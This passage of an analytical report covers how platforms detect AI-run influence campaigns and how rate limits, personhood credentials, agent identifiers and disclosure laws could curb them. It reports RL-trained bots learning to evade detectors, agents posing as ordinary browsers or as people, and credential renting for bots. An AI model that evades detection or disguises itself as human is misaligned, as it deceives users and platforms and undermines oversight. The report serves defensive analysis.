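*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on accounts that ran on language models. The detector combines information from each account's profile, activity patterns and posts. It correctly classified about 98.5% of accounts in the Twitter collection where Trokhymovych and colleagues' detectors had struggled with single posts, and about 97.5% in a collection of simulated bots and real users. Several older detectors did no better than guessing on the simulated bots. The published figures imply that the new detector wrongly flagged about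 1.8% of real users in the Twitter collection and 4.5% in the other.

Real campaigns may be harder to catch. Researchers had identified the Twitter bots because their posts revealed that they ran on a language model, so the collection leaves out bots whose posts gave no such sign. Its genuine users also come from older datasets than its bots. On this collection, a detector using only profile information was as accurate as the full one, so the full detector may partly have learned to tell old data from new.

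La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment in which people used a social network that also contained 80 bots. The bots had learned in training to gain influence while avoiding an automated detector. Ready-made detectors classified 38.5–55.8% of accounts correctly, while calling every account a bot would have been correct for 51.3%. Participants' pooled reports, with more weight given to the more accurate participants, were correct for 64.5%.

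Combining people's reports with predictions from detection software worked better than using either alone, but only after the researchers retrained the software on data from the experiment. A platform facing a new campaign doesn't have such data because it doesn't yet know which accounts are fake.

### Looking for accounts that act together

Accounts that each look ordinary can still look suspicious as a group. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for finding such groups:

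1. Record traces. Investigators start with a guess about what independent users would rarely do, such as posting the same series of images or links, or repeatedly posting at the same moments.
2. Compare accounts. Software measures how much each pair has in common. It can give popular material less weight, since thousands of strangers may share the same news story.
3. Link the improbable pairs. Software connects two accounts if they are too similar for coincidence to be a likely explanation. It leaves out accounts with too little activity to judge.
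4. Inspect the clusters. Linked accounts form clusters, and a person examines what they posted and whether they are deceiving anyone.

The cut-off for connecting accounts has to be strict because, with so many pairs to compare, some will match by chance. Suppose each of the town forum's 1,000 members shares ten links, chosen at random from 1,000 equally popular ones. Of the 499,500 pairs of members, about 1,900 would have at least two links in common. The chance that any pair would have five in common is about one in 270. Two shared links are therefore very weak evidence that something connects the accounts, while five are strong evidence. On a real forum, some links are far more popular than others, which makes chance matches more common. Pacheco and colleagues often kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of connections instead of calculating the odds of each.

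Researchers applied a method for detecting coordination to images that 2,945 Twitter accounts had posted about the Hong Kong protests. They found three suspicious clusters with 315 accounts in total. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. In two of the three cases where the researchers could also run a bot detector, it rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like. A platform that judged accounts one at a time would probably have missed them.

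A cluster is evidence that accounts are connected, but the connection may be innocent. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found contained 404 accounts that had posted the same hashtags in the same order. They had all used Backfire Trump, an app that posted messages supporting stricter gun control on its users' behalf. The method correctly identified a common source for the posts, but it could not show whether 404 people had chosen to let the app post from their accounts or one operator had created all the accounts.

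### Does the method still work on AI campaigns?

Coordination detectors rely on similarities between accounts, and Schroeder and colleagues expect to see fewer of these in varied, adaptive AI swarms. Because operators will keep adapting, the researchers don't expect detection to stop every campaign, but they see it as a way to raise operators' costs and the risk of discovery.

All the networks in Meta's August 2026 report used AI, but Meta says it still identified them through their behaviour, technical indicators and the connections between accounts. It also acted against about 575,000 accounts in Pakistan that it believes someone had mass-produced and stored for later use. Most were dormant, so a text detector would have had little text to analyse.

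But Meta can't count the networks it misses, so its report would look much the same whether it had found nine out of ten or nine out of 90. It found one of the nine, the fake research institute that promoted Russia, only after reviewing information from OpenAI. Meta's record is also little evidence for or against Schroeder and colleagues' forecast, because Meta had yet to face agents at scale. Meta itself describes the defenders' advantage as "likely not indefinite".

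Researchers can measure how many campaigns detectors miss if they plant the campaigns themselves. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added AI-written campaigns with fictional claims to a copy of real data from 195 public Telegram channels, without posting anything on Telegram. Most of the channels discussed the conflicts in Gaza and Iran at least sometimes. Detectors that looked for a single surface trace, such as identical text, worked only on campaigns that left that trace. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even across languages, found all the conspicuous campaigns. When set to catch 80% of a campaign's channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels.

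The same detector did worse on the least conspicuous campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found none from the campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where every detector failed. The simulated channels all ran on one language model, and by the detector's measure a typical one was about 40 times as similar to the others as a real channel was. This complicates Schroeder and colleagues' proposal to test detectors against simulated swarms. Simulations such as *IO Factory* provide campaigns with known members, but a good detector can look useless if the other simulated accounts are unrealistic. If more people on real platforms write their posts with the same few AI models, those posts may also become more alike, which would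 make campaigns harder to detect.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector with low error rates can still flag more real accounts than fake ones if fakes are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of the real accounts. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes and 9,900 of the 990,000 real accounts, so fewer than half of the accounts it flags are fake.

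The detector of Wang and colleagues would do worse on such a platform, despite catching more fakes:

| Detector | Fakes flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Wang and colleagues, error rates on Twitter accounts | 9,870 | 17,820 | 36% |
| Wang and colleagues, error rates on simulated bots and real users | 9,950 | 44,550 | 18% |

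The same detector could be right about 98% of the time in those tests because about half the accounts were bots. How often a flag is right depends as much on the share of accounts that are fake as on the detector. If 10% of the platform's accounts were fake, the first detector in the table would flag 95,000 fakes and 9,000 people, so 91% of its flags would be right.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Running the 19,400 flagged accounts through such a test with the same error rates would leave 9,025 fakes and only 99 people. In practice, the mistakes will often overlap. For example, both tests may flag a new user who has few followers and writes in a second language.

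### Who bears the errors

Mistaken flags mostly affect people who act together openly or rely on the same sources. Members of a union may post the same slogan within an hour because the union asked them to. The disputed overnight sign-ins in Washington State may also have had an innocent cause. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses the need to distinguish deliberate coordination from collective behaviour that emerges on its own.

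The errors can also favour one political side. At the setting that caught the least conspicuous campaign, the detector that Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates are uncertain. Channels that relayed the same news agencies or echoed one another were the most likely to be wrongly flagged. A platform that removed everything this detector flagged would silence some communities far more than others, even unintentionally.

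Detectors can also wrongly flag people whom a campaign has persuaded. In the simulated Telegram, some ordinary channels repeated a planted claim in their own words, and the detector then flagged many of them as part of the campaign. A real resident who picked up an argument from the town forum's 200 agents could be mistaken for another agent.

Users who report suspected bots also make mistakes. In the experiment that La Gatta and colleagues analysed, 30 accounts received a single report, and 16 of those belonged to people. Accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots. Of the 19 accounts with two reports, 12 were bots, as were six of the seven with four. But the number of reports is useful only if the reports are independent. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could falsely report its opponents, and that people may accuse someone of being a bot to discredit them. The accused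 may have no good way to answer, because an AI agent could also write a fluent, patient reply.

The harm from wrongly flagging an account depends on what the company does next. If it only has a trained investigator take a closer look, most users will never notice. If it deletes the account or publicly labels it, the person may lose an audience or a reputation before anyone corrects the mistake. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordinated activity, and to have a process for dealing with false positives. Disclosure gives people a chance to object, but public disclosure also spreads any false accusations.

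### Who should check the detectors?

Platforms hold most of the evidence but have mixed motives. Fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that advertising revenue depends on, and users often can't tell the activity is fake, so they don't leave. Schroeder and colleagues therefore doubt that voluntary measures will be enough. They suggest regulators could require platforms to monitor continuously for coordination and submit to public audits. They also want independent researchers to get data in a form that protects users' privacy.

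Wrongful flags are much easier to measure than missed fakes. In the example with 1,000,000 accounts, auditors could correctly classify a random 1,000 of the 19,400 flagged accounts and estimate the share of real people to within about three percentage points. But only 500 fakes would remain among the 980,600 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about half a fake on average. Auditors would have to check tens of thousands of accounts to get a useful estimate, and they would mistake some fakes for real people. Planting harmless test accounts would take less work, but it would only show how well the platform catches the kinds of fakes the auditors had thought of.

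No single platform sees all of a campaign that runs across several. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions that would agree on standards of evidence, pool information and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could act on those reports under their own laws. OpenAI's tip to Meta shows that such sharing can be useful. Meta also already publishes technical indicators from the networks it removes. An observatory would add outside verification, and could bring in journalists and whistleblowers who see things that platforms don't.

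Data that reveals which accounts belong together could also expose dissidents who organise under false names for safety. Schroeder and colleagues would limit the observatory to narrowly defined inputs that protect privacy, but this would also remove some of the evidence investigators need. They also acknowledge that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively, and that domestic politicians, who are among the main users of manipulation, may not want it exposed. Detailed public reports would help researchers test a finding, but would also show operators what had exposed them.

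Sharing lists of flagged accounts can also spread mistakes. If one platform wrongly flags a tenants' group and others act on the same list, the group could lose its accounts on all of them within hours. Platforms could instead share a description of how a campaign behaved, and each could check its own accounts against it. That would be slower, giving the campaign longer to run.

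## Do rate limits work when accounts are cheap?

Rate limits do little to stop an operator who can cheaply open more accounts, because the operator can switch to another account when one reaches its limit. A rate limit caps how much one account, person or organisation may do in a given time. It applies to everyone, so a platform can use it without first working out which accounts are fake. Rate limits work better when each additional identity is hard to get, but some honest people may then be unable to get even one.

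Suppose a platform limits each account to ten posts a day, and the 10,000 people on it write 2,000 posts a day in total. An operator with 200 accounts can also write 2,000 posts a day without breaking the limit. The operator then holds about 2% of the accounts and writes half of the posts. This is possible because the average person posts only once every five days, far below the limit.

The effect of a lower cap depends on how unevenly people post. Say that on a typical day 600 people post once, 200 post twice, 100 post five times and 50 post ten times, while everyone else only reads:

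| Daily cap per account | Posts by people | Posts by the operator | Operator's share | Human posts lost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 1,750 | 1,000 | 36% | 250 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 400 | 24% | 700 |
| 1 | 950 | 200 | 17% | 1,050 |

A cap helps most when it is set close to ordinary use, but a cap that low also restricts the most active people. With a cap of two, all 700 lost posts come from just 150 people. Some of them may post little of value, but others may be volunteers who answer other people's questions.

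The platform could allow 14 posts a week instead of two a day, so that someone could post ten times in one evening and then go quiet. But the operator could also save up its allowance and publish 2,800 posts in the hour before a vote. Curl avoids this by limiting each contributor to two open code changes. A contributor can send another change once the maintainers have dealt with an earlier one, so the limit adjusts to the team's pace.

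Rate limits make accounts more valuable to an operator. To publish 2,000 posts a day, an operator needs 200 accounts if each can post ten times a day, and 2,000 if each can post only once. If accounts cost ten cents each, the tighter limit raises the bill from $20 to $200, which would stop very few campaigns. At $50 each, it raises the bill from $10,000 to $100,000.

### Why a sign-up test is not enough

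Douceur's 2002 proof shows why even a clever sign-up test can't solve the problem of cheap accounts. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can test newcomers itself or rely on participants it has already accepted to vouch for them, and Douceur found weaknesses in both methods.

A useful test requires something that one participant could not do for several identities at once, such as storing a large amount of data or solving a computational puzzle. In a typical puzzle, the newcomer's computer must find an input that a scrambling function turns into a number ending in many zeros. The computer can only find one by guessing repeatedly, but the system can check the answer in one step.

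A test of computing power has to be easy enough for the weakest honest device to pass. An operator with 200 times that device's computing power can therefore pass it for 200 accounts at once. Unless the system tests all accounts simultaneously, even one slow computer can pass for one account after another, without limit. A forum that people join on different days can't test them all at once.

Vouching fails in a similar way. If the town forum admitted anyone whom three members vouched for, three dishonest members could vouch for any number of invented people. Even a single dishonest newcomer with an ordinary computer could exploit the rule if 1,000 honest members each ran their own tests at different times. The newcomer could pass three members' tests under one name, three other members' tests under a second, and so on, for up to 333 names.

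According to Douceur, a system without an authority can avoid these attacks only under three conditions:

- All participants have nearly the same resources.
- Everyone tests all the identities at the same time.
- The number of vouchers required is greater than the number of dishonest participants.

He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network, even though his model favors defenders by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can jam the network.

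Some systems rely on an authority without their designers realising it. A site that limits posts per internet address, for example, depends on the organisations that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that a change in how such an authority works, even one that seems unrelated, could undermine a system's security. Later researchers mostly did not find a way to do without an authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by approach and found that about half either recommended certifying identities, as Douceur had, or described the problem without offering a solution.

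### Accounts, devices, payments, organisations and people

Platforms can limit something scarcer than accounts. X requires a unique phone number from each contributor to Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts. But *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that phone numbers are not very scarce either, because people can get virtual ones online. It cites an estimate of between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year for the underground market in account registration as of 2022. The range is too wide to be very informative about the market's size, but the market's existence shows that operators can buy accounts instead of creating them.

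An operator can get around a limit per device by buying more devices or imitating them in software. Such a limit can also be unfair to people who share a device, such as 50 people using one library computer, because it treats them as one person. A limit per payment card excludes people who don't have a card, and an operator can get around it with virtual cards.

An organisation can vouch for its members, but this favours people who belong to one. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) advises authors without an institution to register early for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, because verifying their profiles may take a couple of weeks. Capping each organisation would give a university with 3,000 researchers the same allowance as a company with one employee.

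Limits per person are the hardest to evade, provided the platform can tell people apart. To do this, many services ask for a selfie with an identity document. Adler and colleagues note that AI can fake such pictures, and that operators can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. The check also gives the service a person's name and address, when it only needs to confirm that they have not registered before.

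### Did submission caps reduce volume?

Submissions rose under three recent caps, although nobody knows how much they would have risen without the caps. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027, it limited each author to five papers and required authors to put their names on their submissions, post them publicly and record a 20–30 minute video explaining the work.

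The organisers had expected 1,200–1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new policies, according to STOC's explanation of the rules. The public list in November 2026 showed 1,665. The final number may be lower, because STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors missed the 16 November video deadline.

Submissions therefore roughly doubled in the cap's first year. Two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%. Their slower growth doesn't show that STOC's rules backfired, because STOC already knew those totals when it explained its policies, so authors at the other conferences had worked with earlier AI models. A cap per author doesn't limit the total if more authors arrive. For example, 333 people, each writing five papers alone, could have supplied all 1,665.

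The video may discourage careless submissions more than the cap does. A listed author must present the work on camera, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. AI can help with the slides, but the author still has to spend time recording the talk. However, reviewers have little time to watch. The videos for 1,665 papers would last between 555 and 833 hours in total, and STOC does not require anyone to watch them.

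The machine-learning conference ICLR had a larger increase. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. For 2027 it limited each author to 20 papers, or to one if nobody on the team was qualified to review. STOC's organisers put ICLR's 2027 total at 60,000, about three times as many, though this rounded figure may include papers that ICLR will not count as valid.

ICLR's own figures help explain why its limits could not hold down total submissions. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before. The one-paper rule affected more people. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those, or about 8% of all submissions, came from authors who had sent more than one such paper. Rejecting all of these would still have been far too little to offset a tripling.

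The rule also affects good researchers. In 2026, reviewers accepted papers from teams without a reviewer about half as often as papers from teams with one, but many of those they accepted were excellent. ICLR acknowledges that the limit may constrain people from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of strong papers. The rule also gives qualified reviewers a reason to add their names to papers they did not work on. The cap of 20 papers per reviewer restrains this, but 100 willing reviewers could still make room for 2,000 papers.

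The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, found that AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 applications in one round. It then announced that from 25 September 2025 it would accept at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project (NIH, 2025). It expected the limit to affect relatively few people.

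The number of applications still rose. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 funding round. By early September, the January 2027 round already had more than 35,000, with small-business deadlines still to come. To cope, most review panels will discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of about half. This cuts an application's chance of being discussed by roughly a third, even though no single researcher can flood the system any more.

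The NIH figures don't isolate the effect of AI or of the cap. NIH awarded fewer grants in the 2025 fiscal year and fewer still in 2026, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), and researchers may apply more often when they expect to be turned down. The cap was also loose at first. Applications from before 25 September did not count towards the 2025 limit, according to the University of Utah (2025), so a researcher could submit six by the end of December and another six from 1 January.

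### Wikipedia's limits on bots

Wikipedia combines a speed limit with prior approval. Under the English edition's bot policy, operators must describe what their bot will do and get approval, usually after a trial. The bot then runs from its own labelled account. The speed guideline is about one edit every ten seconds, or one every five seconds for urgent work.

Even the slower speed allows 8,640 edits a day, so the limit does more to give people time to stop a faulty bot than to keep the volume down. The AI agents that took over the small German wikis in 2026 together averaged about 500 edits a day, and a moderator still could not keep up. Wikipedia's speed limit would not have stopped them, but requiring bots to get approval would have given the moderator grounds to block them at once, without judging each page.

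Volunteers have to spend time reading requests for approval. The process suits Wikipedia's bots because one approved task, such as repairing broken links, may involve thousands of similar edits. If every member of a forum had to apply before using a personal agent, there could be more applications than anyone has time to read.

### Who would a charge deter?

Charging for each account makes a large operation more expensive without requiring anyone to prove who they are. At $1 a month each, 200 accounts would cost $200 a month. But the network that Meta traced to France and Spain spent about $21,400 on advertising, enough to pay for nearly 1,800 such accounts for a year. Adler and colleagues argue that fees burden people with low incomes most and do too little to deter especially profitable abuse.

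Refundable deposits can separate careful contributors from careless ones more cheaply. Suppose a software project pays $500 for a valid vulnerability report and asks for a $30 deposit, which it keeps if the report is wrong. Someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time would lose an average of $3.50 per report, while someone who is right half the time would still gain an average of $235.

Refundable deposits work only if somebody can judge each contribution fairly. A software maintainer can check whether a reported flaw exists, but a forum moderator can't decide whether a member's opinion on closing the high street is valid. Deposits would not have prevented curl's later flood of reports either, because most of them described real faults and their senders would have got their money back. Deposits would also keep away newcomers who can't risk $30.

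Computational puzzles require computing time for each post instead of money, and they are a poor fit for comments because devices differ in speed. Suppose each post requires ten seconds of work on an operator's computer, which costs five cents an hour to run. The operator could publish 1,000 posts for about 14 cents. Raising the cost to one cent per post would require a puzzle that takes 12 minutes on that machine and two hours on a phone a tenth as fast. Puzzles make more sense against attacks that depend on millions of requests than against comment campaigns, since an operator can dominate a town's discussion with a few hundred comments.

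### How personhood credentials work

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is one real person, designed so that it doesn't have to reveal who that person is. Adler and colleagues propose using these credentials to limit each person's activity while letting people stay anonymous. Some of them worked for AI or digital-identity companies, which could benefit from such a system, but the group does not endorse a particular design. They assume that AI cannot pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography.

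In outline, a credential could work as follows:

1. An issuer checks the person. A government office, for example, looks at a passport or tax record and confirms that it has not already given this person a credential. The person's phone creates a long secret number, and the office signs it digitally without seeing it.
2. The person proves that they have a credential. When they join the town forum, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum learns that the phone holds a secret signed by the issuer, but not the secret or the person's name.
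3. The phone creates a pseudonym for that service. It combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a code, and proves that it did so correctly. The same person always gets the same code on the forum, so they can't register twice without the forum noticing. A newspaper's website would receive a different code, and the two sites could not tell from their codes that they had the same user.

Adler and colleagues require this separation to hold even if the issuer and the services share their records. The issuer knows who received a credential but can't see where they use it, and a service can recognise a returning user without knowing who they are. Credentials would also have to expire, or holders would have to confirm them regularly, so that stolen ones don't work forever.

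Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving at most one credential per person, because a sole issuer would have too much power. This slightly weakens the limit. If the forum accepted credentials from four issuers, an operator acting alone could open four accounts and, with a cap of ten daily posts per account, write 40 posts a day. That is far fewer than the 2,000 it could write with 200 accounts.

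A service could let people post without a credential but limit unverified accounts more strictly, or let readers filter those accounts out. It could also allow each person a limited number of unconnected accounts, such as one for work and another for discussing an illness.

### Counting posts without linking them

Even if a person uses a different pseudonym on each service, all their posts on any one service are still linked. After 300 posts on a town forum, they might have revealed enough about their street, job and children to be identified. Anonymous rate-limited tokens avoid this by capping how much each person can post without revealing which posts share an author.

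Suppose the forum allows ten posts a day. For each post, the member's phone combines its secret, the forum's name, the date and a number from one to ten into a one-use code. It then proves that the secret has a valid signature and that the number is within the range. The forum stores the code and publishes the post.

The ten codes look unrelated, so the forum can't tell whether they came from one person or ten. For an eleventh post, the phone would have to reuse a number, which would produce a code the forum had already stored. The forum would reject the post without learning who had reached the limit. The next day, the phone could use the new date to produce ten new codes.

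This gives people more privacy but gives the forum less control. If someone uses one token to post a threat, the forum can remove the threat but can't tell which later tokens belong to the same person. Readers also can't tell when one person has written ten posts that agree with one another. A forum that wants to ban people or let them build a reputation therefore needs persistent pseudonyms. Tokens suit a service that only needs to ration something, such as free trials or complaints to a council.

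### Systems in use

World ID, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is the best-known attempt to give each person one anonymous credential. It photographs people's irises with a special device to check that they have not enrolled before. Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that some governments had restricted the project's data collection, alleging that it broke local laws, and that some of those restrictions had ended.

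Iris scans help people without documents because they don't require a passport, but a person can't replace an iris the way they can replace a stolen password. Mistakes become more likely as a system grows, because it has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If two strangers' scans had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a system with ten million members would wrongly turn away about 1% of newcomers as duplicates. With a billion members, it would turn away about 63%. A large system would need a much lower error rate and a way for people to appeal.

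The European Union requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Adler and colleagues count the wallet among the projects that aim to let people prove something about themselves while disclosing as little as possible. But proving one's age or nationality does not by itself limit how many accounts one can open. A wallet could support a cap per person only if it stopped its holder from appearing to the same service as several people.

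Reddit checks that an account is run by a human only when its behaviour looks automated, so most members never have to prove they are human. The checks are therefore only as reliable as Reddit's detection of automated behaviour. An agent that behaves enough like a person will not be checked, and a real newcomer who posts unusually often might be.

### Rented and stolen credentials

An operator can also pay real people for their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect that if services let people use a credential without limit, "authentication farms" will appear, where workers verify accounts and then hand them to bots. These farms would resemble the services that already pay people to solve tests meant to block bots.

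The operator would probably have to pay more to rent a credential, because each person has only one per issuer and could lose access to a service if it banned the account. But someone who never uses the town forum would lose little by being banned from it. If 200 people each accepted $5 a month, the operator would pay $1,000 for 60,000 posts, or less than two cents each. Reducing the cap from ten posts a day to one would raise that to about 17 cents. The forum could also accept only credentials that prove local residence, so the operator would have fewer people to rent from.

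Frequent checks that the original holder still has the credential would make renting and theft harder. They would also annoy honest users, and Adler and colleagues warn that people less comfortable with technology, including many older adults, might give up. Those people are common targets of online deception, so if they gave up, they would lose a protection they particularly need.

### People without credentials

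About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. A system based on passports would exclude people online who are already excluded offline. It would do less harm if people needed a credential only for additional features, but the operators of a service under heavy attack may be tempted to require one for everything.

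A government that controls who gets credentials can refuse them to its critics, or keep the necessary equipment out of the country. If readers have learned to distrust unverified accounts, this would discredit those critics even if their posts stay up. Critics who do get a credential may still keep quiet simply because they fear the government can trace it. They would have some reason to worry, because the cryptography hides only the credential. A website might still recognise someone by their browser, or trick them into uploading an identity card.

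A dishonest official at an issuer could also create credentials for 200 invented people and give them to a friendly campaign. The privacy that protects real users would help conceal the fraud, since no service could trace a suspicious credential back to a name. Auditors could compare the number of credentials with the population, but that might expose a million extra credentials and not 200. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits and a choice of issuers, although each additional issuer could also cheat.

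Personhood credentials would also make mistaken bans more serious. One of their main attractions is that a platform could stop someone it had banned from returning under a new name. But a person flagged by a faulty detector would be shut out just as effectively as an operator.

### Real people with agents

A personhood credential doesn't stop its holder from handing an account to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues see some benefit in this, because an agent could prove that it acts for a real person without naming that person. If the agent misbehaved, the service could suspend its owner's right to use verified agents. An operator could also no longer claim that 200 agents represented 200 different people.

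A flood of posts from personal agents would still get through. If all 10,000 people on the platform let an agent post up to the cap of ten, they would produce 100,000 posts a day instead of 2,000, all with valid credentials. Even a cap of one post would allow 10,000 a day. A platform could forbid people to delegate their accounts, but it would then have to look for signs of delegation, such as activity at all hours, and an owner can hide this by telling the agent to stop at midnight.

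## Does it help to show which participants are machines?

Labels and identifiers help people and platforms discount AI agents whose operators disclose them, but do much less against agents whose operators hide them. Experiments also suggest that telling people a speaker is an AI barely reduces how much it persuades them.

A visibility rule requires operators or platforms to show which participants are machines, or how much the machines are doing. Under such a rule, the town forum might have reported its poll as 30 people and 200 agents for closing the high street, and 70 people against. A councillor would then have seen that most of the people who voted opposed the closure, even though the total was 230 to 70 in favour.

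There are four main ways to make machine activity visible, and each addresses a different harm:

| What others can see | Harm it could reduce | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A label on an account, such as Reddit's "[App]" | False consensus, because readers can discount the account's likes and votes | Whether 200 labelled accounts share one operator |
| A label on content, such as "AI-generated" | Mistaking an invented picture or story for a record of something real | Whether a real person holds the view expressed |
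| An identifier that links an agent to its operator | Repeated abuse, because a platform can limit or block everything from one source | Usually invisible to ordinary readers |
| Published totals of automated activity | Crowding out that nobody has noticed | Which participants are machines |

The best-known totals for machine activity online describe web traffic, which is a poor guide to who is posting. In June 2026, automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content, according to Cloudflare data reported by PPC Land. Fortune (2026) cites figures from the security firm HUMAN showing that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms grew almost 80-fold in a year. A notice that agents wrote 1,000 of today's 1,100 comments would be more useful to a forum's members, but the forum could publish it only if it knew which accounts were agents.

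### What an identifier contains

Alan Chan and colleagues describe agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An identifier accompanies an agent's output and lets certain parties trace an action to the agent, its user, its developer and whoever deployed it. It can also carry an "agent card" that describes the agent and the system it runs on.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, much as each aircraft of the same type has its own registration. Thousands of unrelated people may use agents that run on one model, so a council that blocked the model to stop one flood of complaints would also shut out everyone else using it. With separate identifiers, the council could act against only the agent responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers could help people respond to incidents,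 but warns that attackers could steal them or use them to target particular agents and their users.

An identifier may also mean nothing outside the service that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes these local identifiers from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A global identifier could reveal that the same agent is posting on the town forum and under the local newspaper's articles. It could also let the two sites combine what they know about the agent's owner.

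### How signed requests work

The scheme that companies have begun to adopt, Web Bot Auth, identifies the service behind an agent. Older methods rely largely on the name a program gives itself, which any other program can copy. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes how a cryptographic signature spares a website from taking the sender's word for it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the details in a draft internet standard:

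1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. It attaches the signature, the address of the public key and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours away.
3. The website, or a firm that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
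4. The website decides what to do with requests from that address. It can record them, limit their number, let them through or block them.

A valid signature shows that whoever sent the request holds the private key. It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another, and 200 signed agents at 200 addresses may belong to one person. Meunier and Major designed the scheme for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. They also warn that websites can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, since most requests are unsigned.

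The signature doesn't have to cover a comment's text, either. To prove that nobody changed the words along the way, an agent has to add a digital fingerprint of the text.

Shared agents create a further problem, because a signature from Meta could show the town forum that 200 comments came through Muse, but not whether 200 users or one sent them. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes losing sight of the user as a general problem for websites. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that one response is a "Hashed User ID", a code that lets a website act against a single account behind a shared agent. A forum could then limit each Muse user's posts without blocking Muse altogether.

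### Few agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents. Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

Other large companies have since started signing their agents' requests. On 4 May 2026, Google published instructions for checking its agents' signatures, but it signs only some requests and still calls the scheme experimental. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it. Few of Muse's requests carried a signature by the end of the month, so a forum that admitted only signed agents would have turned away most genuine Muse users.

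Websites can also treat agents worse for identifying themselves honestly. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 10,000 of the most popular websites, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of ChatGPT's page-reading agent, changing nothing else. About 21% of the sites refused the request under the agent's name and 5% sent a different page. Only 0.5% refused a request under the name of another browser, Firefox.

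Proof of identity removed much of this penalty. An AI company's own page-reader, working from an address that sites could verify, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to give the researchers' imitation of it. These sites were deciding who could read their pages, but a forum that restricts agents from posting gives operators a similar reason to pass their agents off as people. Rewarding agents that identify themselves could counteract this. Shopify, which runs online shops, lets signed agents qualify for higher rate limits, according to the security vendor CHEQ.

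### What the law requires

The European Union's main disclosure rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who must do what:

- A provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and offers or uses it under their own name, must design it to tell people that they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. This covers AI bots on social media. Agents should also disclose whom they act for.
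- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must add marks that software can read.
- A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional who uses an AI system, must label deepfakes. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The EU delayed other parts of the Act in June 2026 but kept most of Article 50 on schedule. The one extension gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission and national authorities gained their enforcement powers in August as well, so they have had only four months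 to use them.

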